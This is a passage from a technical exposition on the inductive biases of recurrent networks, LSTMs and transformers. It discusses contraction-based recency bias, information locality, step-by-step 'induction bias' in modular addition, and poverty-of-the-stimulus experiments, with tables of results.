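They tried this on two kinds of sequence. One recorded 10,000 changes in the activity of a chaotic laser, each reduced to one of four symbols. The other consisted of nested strings such as `122443`, where every 1 is matched by a later 3 and every 2 by a later 4, like two kinds of bracket with all the opening brackets before the closing ones. For comparison, they used a variable-length Markov model, which predicts from the last few symbols and uses a longer context only where that changes the prediction.

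The table gives the average loss on new sequences, scaled so that giving all four symbols equal probability scores 1. The networks had 16 units, and their figures are averages over ten runs.

| | Laser | Nested strings |
|---|---|---|
| Variable-length Markov model | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Clusters from untrained networks | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Trained networks | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Best possible | – | 0.477 |

On the laser data, training the network improved on the untrained clusters by only 0.03. A reader who saw a plot of the trained network's clusters would probably have credited training for them, although random weights gave nearly the same predictions. On the nested strings, training closed 0.16 of the 0.20 gap between the untrained clusters and the best possible score. Predicting the second half of these strings required remembering the first half, not just the most recent symbols. But more than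 half of the strings had only two or four symbols, so the test rarely required a long memory.

Kolen disagrees with Tiňo and colleagues less than their conclusions suggest. The clusters carry useful information because recent symbols help to predict the next one in most sequences. But networks with random weights have them too, so their presence doesn't show what training added. Tiňo and colleagues recommend always comparing a trained network with Markov models and with predictors taken from the same network before training.

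Plots of a trained network's hidden states also need an untrained network for comparison. Strobelt and colleagues found that noun phrases and verb phrases formed largely separate groups in a trained LSTM, but they didn't report the same plot for an untrained one. If the groups had also appeared there, the plot would have shown mostly that the two kinds of phrase contain different words. Maheswaranathan and colleagues did make this comparison for their sentiment networks.

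Kolen also objected to replacing a network with a finite automaton extracted from its clusters, arguing that trivial changes in how a researcher observes the network can lead to very different kinds of machine. Tiňo and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the network's own update and replacing only its output layer.

### Why recent input determines the cluster

Write $F_s$ for the update that the network makes when it reads symbol $s$. Suppose that every such update brings any two hidden states closer together by at least a factor $C$ below 1:

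$$\lVert F_s(h)-F_s(h')\rVert \le C\,\lVert h-h'\rVert$$

Mathematicians call an update with this property a contraction. Now take two texts that begin differently but share their last $n$ symbols, and let $d$ be the distance between their hidden states just before the shared part. After one shared symbol the distance is at most $Cd$, after two it is at most $C^2d$, and after all of them

$$\lVert h_{\text{first}}-h_{\text{second}}\rVert \le C^n d$$

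If $C=0.5$ and the two states start at a distance of 2, they are at most $2\times0.5^5=0.0625$ apart after five shared symbols, whatever the earlier parts of the texts were.

A network with one unit and two symbols shows how this produces groups. Let the update be

$$h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + 0.5\,x_t$$

with $x_t=1$ for the symbol a and $x_t=-1$ for b. The hidden state always lies between −1 and 1, and its last two symbols determine which quarter of that range it falls in:

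| Last two symbols | Hidden state |
|---|---|
| bb | −1 to −0.5 |
| ab | −0.5 to 0 |
| ba | 0 to 0.5 |
| aa | 0.5 to 1 |

The third symbol from the end determines which half of that quarter the state falls in, and so on. If we change the two factors to 0.4 and 0.6, gaps open between the ranges, and a plot shows separate clusters with smaller clusters inside them, even though nobody trained this network to group texts by their endings.

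Whether a real network has a $C$ below 1 depends on its weights. In a plain recurrent network, $C$ is at most the steepest slope of the squashing function multiplied by the most that the recurrent weight matrix can stretch a vector. Tiňo and colleagues used the logistic function $\sigma$, whose slope never exceeds 0.25, and drew their initial weights at random between −0.5 and 0.5. Such a random 16-by-16 matrix typically stretches a vector by a factor of at most about 2.3, so $C$ is typically no more than roughly 0.58.

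At that rate, an untrained network would lose the information about whether a distant subject was singular or plural within a few words. "The key to the cabinet in the hall" and "The keys to the cabinet in the hall" end in the same six words, and after those words less than 4% of the difference between the two hidden states could remain. The network therefore has a strong bias towards recent input before training, which is visible in a plot of its hidden states.

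### Where the argument stops

The guarantee no longer holds when the weights are large. With tanh in place of $\sigma$, the steepest slope is 1, so the same random matrix gives a bound of about 2.3 instead of 0.58. A bound above 1 means this proof no longer rules out that the network retains information, but it doesn't show that the network does.

Training can also take a network out of the range where the proof applies, and some tasks require this. If an update is a contraction, repeating the same input drives the network to a single fixed point from any starting state. The network that Sussillo and Barak analysed had one stable state for a positive pulse and another for a negative one, so its update couldn't be a contraction. The update in Wiles and Elman's counting network wasn't a contraction either, because its deviations grew with every b.

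In an LSTM, the argument depends on the forget gate. If two texts produce the same gate values and candidates over the text they share, each shared token multiplies the difference between their cell states by $f_t$, so a forget gate near 1 preserves almost all of it.

In an untrained LSTM, the forget gate is usually far from 1. When the initial weights are small, the gate's input is close to 0, and $\sigma(0)=0.5$, so only about 3% of a difference in the cell state remains after five tokens. Some programmers start the gate's constant term at 1, which raises the gate to 0.73 and the remaining share to about 21%. An LSTM with ordinary initial weights therefore mostly has to learn to retain information over many tokens. This is consistent with how Karpathy and colleagues' LSTM trained, since it first learned to use a single character of context and later learned to use longer contexts.

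### From one network to a design

The contraction argument holds for every network with small enough weights. No comparable proof exists for most of what networks learn, so researchers have to estimate a network design's inductive bias from samples.

Agreement among a few seeds is weak evidence of what a network design usually learns. Even if 63% of networks with a given design learned something other than a particular rule, three networks with different seeds would all learn that rule about 5% of the time. For 20 networks, the same calculation gives 14% instead of 63%. The wide variation between seeds in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* shows that this is a practical problem.

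Training with more random seeds doesn't help if the training data favour one rule, so researchers also have to vary the data, for example by removing the sentences that distinguish the two rules or by changing the word order.

Artificial languages make this easier, but it is hard to generalise from success on them. *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2019), a workshop report, points out that if a design can't learn a pattern from plentiful artificial data, there is reason to doubt that it can do so from natural text. Success on artificial data is weaker evidence that the design will learn the pattern from natural text, where the sentences that distinguish between the competing rules may be rare.

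### Altered versions of English

Comparing natural languages is a poor way to vary the data, as *Examining the Inductive Bias of Neural Language Models with Artificial Languages* (2021) explains. Any two languages differ in many ways at once, and there are too few languages to separate the effects statistically. Earlier studies that looked for correlations between a language's grammatical features and a model's performance found none.

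Ravfogel and colleagues (2019), in *Studying the Inductive Biases of RNNs with Synthetic Variations of Natural Languages*, instead made variants of one language by altering features of a grammatically annotated corpus, including its word order. They trained recurrent networks on these variants. Given a sentence with its verb missing, the networks had to predict whether the verb's subject and object were singular or plural. They did better with subject-verb-object order, as in "the keys open the door".

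A bias towards nearby words would explain this, because in subject-object-verb order, as in "the keys the door open", the object separates the subject from the verb. But English with a changed word order keeps its other features, and some of these may suit one order better than another. The 2021 paper therefore uses fully artificial languages, which also allow control over details such as whether the adjective comes before the noun.

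Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, tested the preference for nearby information more directly. They measured how uncertain the next symbol remains when only the $m-1$ symbols before it are known:

$$H_m = -\sum_{c} p(c)\sum_{y} p(y\mid c)\log p(y\mid c)$$

Here $c$ runs over all strings of $m-1$ symbols and $y$ over all possible next symbols. This quantity, called the $m$-local entropy, is low when the previous $m-1$ symbols nearly determine the next one.

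They took about 200,000 newspaper sentences and reordered the words by fixed, reversible rules. One rule reversed each sentence. Another moved the words in even positions to the front, so that "The keys to the cabinet are rusty" becomes "keys the are The to cabinet rusty". Others shuffled the words within windows of three to seven, or across the whole sentence, using the same permutation for all sentences of the same length. With different random permutations, this gave 124 versions of the corpus, including the original.

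None of these changes destroys information, so the lowest possible loss is the same for every version. A learner with no preference about word order should therefore learn all of them equally easily. Someya and colleagues trained a one-layer LSTM with 512 units and a four-layer transformer on each version, with five random seeds.

| Version of the corpus | 4-local entropy |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.92 |
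| Reversed | 2.98 |
| Shuffled in windows of three | 3.68 |
| Even positions first | 3.76 |
| Shuffled in windows of seven | 4.03 |
| Shuffled across the sentence | 4.60 |

LSTMs and transformers both had higher loss on the versions with higher local entropy. For $m=4$, a linear fit explained about 92% of the variation in loss for each type of model. A second corpus showed the same general trend.

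The fit is impressive, but local entropy wasn't the only thing that changed. When the shuffle covers the whole sentence, the order depends on the sentence's length, which isn't available at the start to a model reading from left to right, so the model has to infer which permutation applies while it is predicting. This probably accounts for part of the difficulty, and Someya and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational.

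They also generated 225 random automata that produce strings of symbols, in nine combinations of size and alphabet, and calculated the local entropy and the best possible loss exactly for each. The amount by which a model's loss exceeded that minimum correlated positively with local entropy in all nine groups. The correlations were weaker for LSTMs (0.12 to 0.70) than for transformers (0.29 to 0.86). With 25 automata in a group, each counted once, a correlation has to exceed about 0.40 to pass the usual 5% test. For $m=4$, four of the nine LSTM correlations fall below that threshold, compared with one for transformers.

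The contraction argument can't fully explain these results. A transformer has no recurrent state that shrinks old differences at every token, yet local entropy affected it at least as much. Part of the preference may come from gradient descent or from predicting one token at a time, which both designs share.

### Short relations before long ones

Another possible source is the order in which networks learn. *Word Interdependence Exposes How LSTMs Compose Representations* (2020) cites earlier work in which LSTMs picked up local information, such as parts of speech, well before the topic of a document. It considers several reasons for the delay:

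- Long relations are less frequent and less consistent. A text contains "the" followed by a noun far more often than "either" followed some words later by "or".
- Familiar short patterns between the two ends of a relation might weaken the gradient that has to pass through them.
- A network that has already learned the short patterns might be stuck with a solution from which the long rule is hard to reach.

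All of these occur together in natural text, so the paper uses artificial data in which one symbol predicts another across a string of other symbols. These intervening strings are familiar to the network in one training set and unfamiliar in the other. The researchers control the frequency and consistency of the long relation, so they can examine the effect of familiarity separately.

The second and third explanations predict that familiar material should make the long relation harder to learn. If the network instead learns long relations by building on shorter constituents within them that it already represents well, familiar material should help. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (Saphra and Lopez, 2020) argues that LSTMs learn in this bottom-up way.

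If this is right, whether an LSTM can carry information across ten words depends partly on which words they are. A network might connect "keys" with "are" across "to the cabinet", a very common type of phrase, but lose the connection across ten words in an unfamiliar arrangement. A trajectory plotted for one kind of intervening phrase would then be a poor guide to others. The stage of training at which the plot was made would also matter, since a network early in training could have learned the pieces but not yet the relation between them.

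### One update for every length

Recurrence also favours solutions that repeat the same operation. A recurrent network applies one function $F$ at every token, so whatever it learns to do at the third token is also available at the thirtieth. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) calls this preference for step-by-step updates an induction bias, after the step from $n$ to $n+1$ in a proof by induction.

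Ebrahimi and colleagues' main task is addition modulo $m$. The model reads whole numbers from 0 to $m-1$ and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by $m$. For the numbers 2, 1, 0, 3, 4 and $m=5$, the running totals modulo 5 are 2, 3, 3, 1 and 0, so the answer is 0. They trained models on the final answer alone, on all the running totals written out after the whole sequence, or on the running total at each number.

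For each combination, the researchers searched for the smallest training set from which a model could learn the task. They did 15 training runs per set, with three learning rates and five seeds, and counted the set as sufficient if at least one run succeeded. The whole study took more than 200,000 training runs. The table shows the results for $m=5$ and sequences of 2 to 20 numbers.

| Examples needed | Final answer only | Totals after the sequence | Total at each number |
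|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Not learned | 1,700 | 2,000,000 |
| LSTM | Not learned | 68,100 | 80 |

The LSTM needed only 80 examples when the training signal followed its step-by-step updates. It did much worse when it had to read the whole sequence and then reproduce every total, probably because it had to store all the numbers in its hidden state. The transformer could look back at the numbers and at the totals it had already written, and needed far fewer examples in that format.

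Neither model learned the task in the table when trained on the final answer alone. On the easier task with $m=2$, where the model only has to output whether the sum is odd, the LSTM needed 64 training sequences, while the transformer didn't learn it even from the largest training set available. Model size is unlikely to explain the difference, since the dimensions Ebrahimi and colleagues give imply about 4.7 million weights in the main part of each model.

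They also tested whether a model uses one method for all lengths. They added up the examples needed to train a separate model for each length and divided by the number needed to train one model on all the lengths together:

$$\kappa = \frac{\sum_{n=2}^{L}N_n^*}{N_{\text{joint}}^*}$$

Here $N_n^*$ is the number of examples needed to learn length $n$ alone, and $N_{\text{joint}}^*$ is the number needed to learn the mixture. If nine lengths need 100 examples each and the mixture needs 300, $\kappa$ is 3, and training on each length helps the model learn the others. A value near 1 suggests that the model learns a separate solution for each length, and a value below 1 means that the lengths interfere with one another.

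The LSTM's $\kappa$ was well above 1 except when the model had to write the totals out afterwards. The transformer's $\kappa$ was about 1 or lower in every format, and 0.28 in its best format. The same pattern appeared on a second task, in which the model had to track five objects as they changed places.

The strongest evidence about inductive bias comes from tests on longer sequences. A model that adds each number to a running total and a model with a separate method for every length can both fit the same training data, but only the first will work on new lengths. On sequences twice as long as any in training, the LSTMs trained to give the running total at each number were perfect for every $m$ up to 20. The transformers were at or near chance in every condition.

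These results also show that training can move a recurrent network far from its initial bias. An untrained network forgets the beginning of a sequence, but in modular addition the first number matters as much as the last, so a network that kept this bias would fail.

However, a training set counts as sufficient if at least one of 15 runs succeeds, which shows what a design can learn but little about what it usually learns. If each run had a one-in-ten chance of success, a set would still pass about 79% of the time. Step-by-step updates also help more on these tasks than on ordinary text. In Li and Merrill's comparison on real text, the transformer was better than the hybrid at closing brackets, even though a bracket count is also a running total.

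### Hierarchical and linear rules

Linguists have long argued about what bias a learner needs to acquire English grammar. To turn "The man who did read the book will leave" into a question, a speaker moves the main clause's auxiliary to the front, which gives "Will the man who did read the book leave?" A learner could instead move the first auxiliary in the sentence, which gives "Did the man who read the book will leave?" Both rules give the same question for "The man will leave". Children rarely hear sentences that show which rule is correct, yet they learn the first one. According to the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, they must therefore have an innate bias towards rules based on sentence structure.

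In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) tested whether networks that read one sentence and write out another generalise by hierarchical or linear rules. Networks built around a sentence's grammatical tree generalised hierarchically more often than ordinary recurrent networks did.

In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) asked the same question about language models trained on roughly as much text as a child hears. They trained transformers, LSTMs and 5-gram models on 10 to 100 million words, mostly transcribed speech at the smaller sizes. For sizes up to 50 million words, they made a version of the corpus without any sentences that directly support the right rule over its rival. They trained each neural model with three seeds.

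The test has 500 pairs of sentences for each of nine constructions, and a model is right if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence. The pairs cover questions, island constraints, reflexives, and when "want to" can become "wanna". Island constraints forbid questions such as "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" Reflexives have to match the right noun, so "The boy said the girl likes herself" is correct, but "himself" would be wrong there. The large model GPT-5.4 scored above 90% on all nine constructions.

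The table shows the results for three of the four areas when the direct evidence was missing, with training sizes in millions of words.

| Accuracy (%) | Questions, 10 | Questions, 50 | Islands, 10 | Islands, 50 | Reflexives, 10 | Reflexives, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 55.7 | 53.8 | 68.2 | 72.2 | 52.8 | 65.1 |
| LSTM | 53.4 | 45.8 | 74.7 | 82.9 | 49.8 | 55.4 |
| 5-gram model | 60.7 | 56.9 | 58.3 | 61.4 | 45.3 | 43.1 |

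Yang and colleagues conclude that transformers generalise above chance in all four areas from only 10 million words. Chance is too low a standard for questions, because the 5-gram model beat both neural models even though it sees only four words of context and can't apply the hierarchical rule in general. Some of the pairs must contain local clues, so the transformer's score of 55.7% isn't evidence that it prefers the hierarchical rule. More text didn't help, and the LSTM fell below 50%.

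The results for islands were much stronger. Both neural models clearly beat the 5-gram model, and the LSTM led the transformer by 6 to 11 points. On reflexives, the LSTM was at chance with 10 million words but reached 75.9% with 100 million words of unfiltered text. So an LSTM doesn't have a single preference for or against hierarchical rules across all of these constructions.

Restoring the direct evidence made no consistent difference. At 10 million words of training data, the LSTM's accuracy on questions was 53.5% with this evidence and 53.4% without it. The result is less surprising given that such sentences made up only about 0.2% of the corpus.

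The scores for "wanna" also depended heavily on the seed. The LSTM trained on 10 million words averaged 65.3%, with a standard deviation of 19.3 points across its three runs.

Yang and colleagues also tried to add useful biases to a small transformer trained on 10 million words. They first trained one version on strings of brackets, so that it met nested structure before it met English. In another, they guided the attention mechanism with the grammatical tree of each sentence. A third had a temporary preference for recent words, produced by subtracting a penalty from the attention score of each earlier token:

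$$\text{penalty} = 0.6^{\,t}\times\text{distance in tokens}$$

Here $t$ is the number of the current pass through the training text, so the penalty has almost vanished by the tenth pass.

Guidance from grammatical trees gave the best results on broad tests of grammar and helped with questions and reflexives, but it didn't help with islands. Combining the bracket strings with the preference for recent words did help with islands. Each bias had only one implementation and one set of training settings, so a different version might have helped with other constructions.
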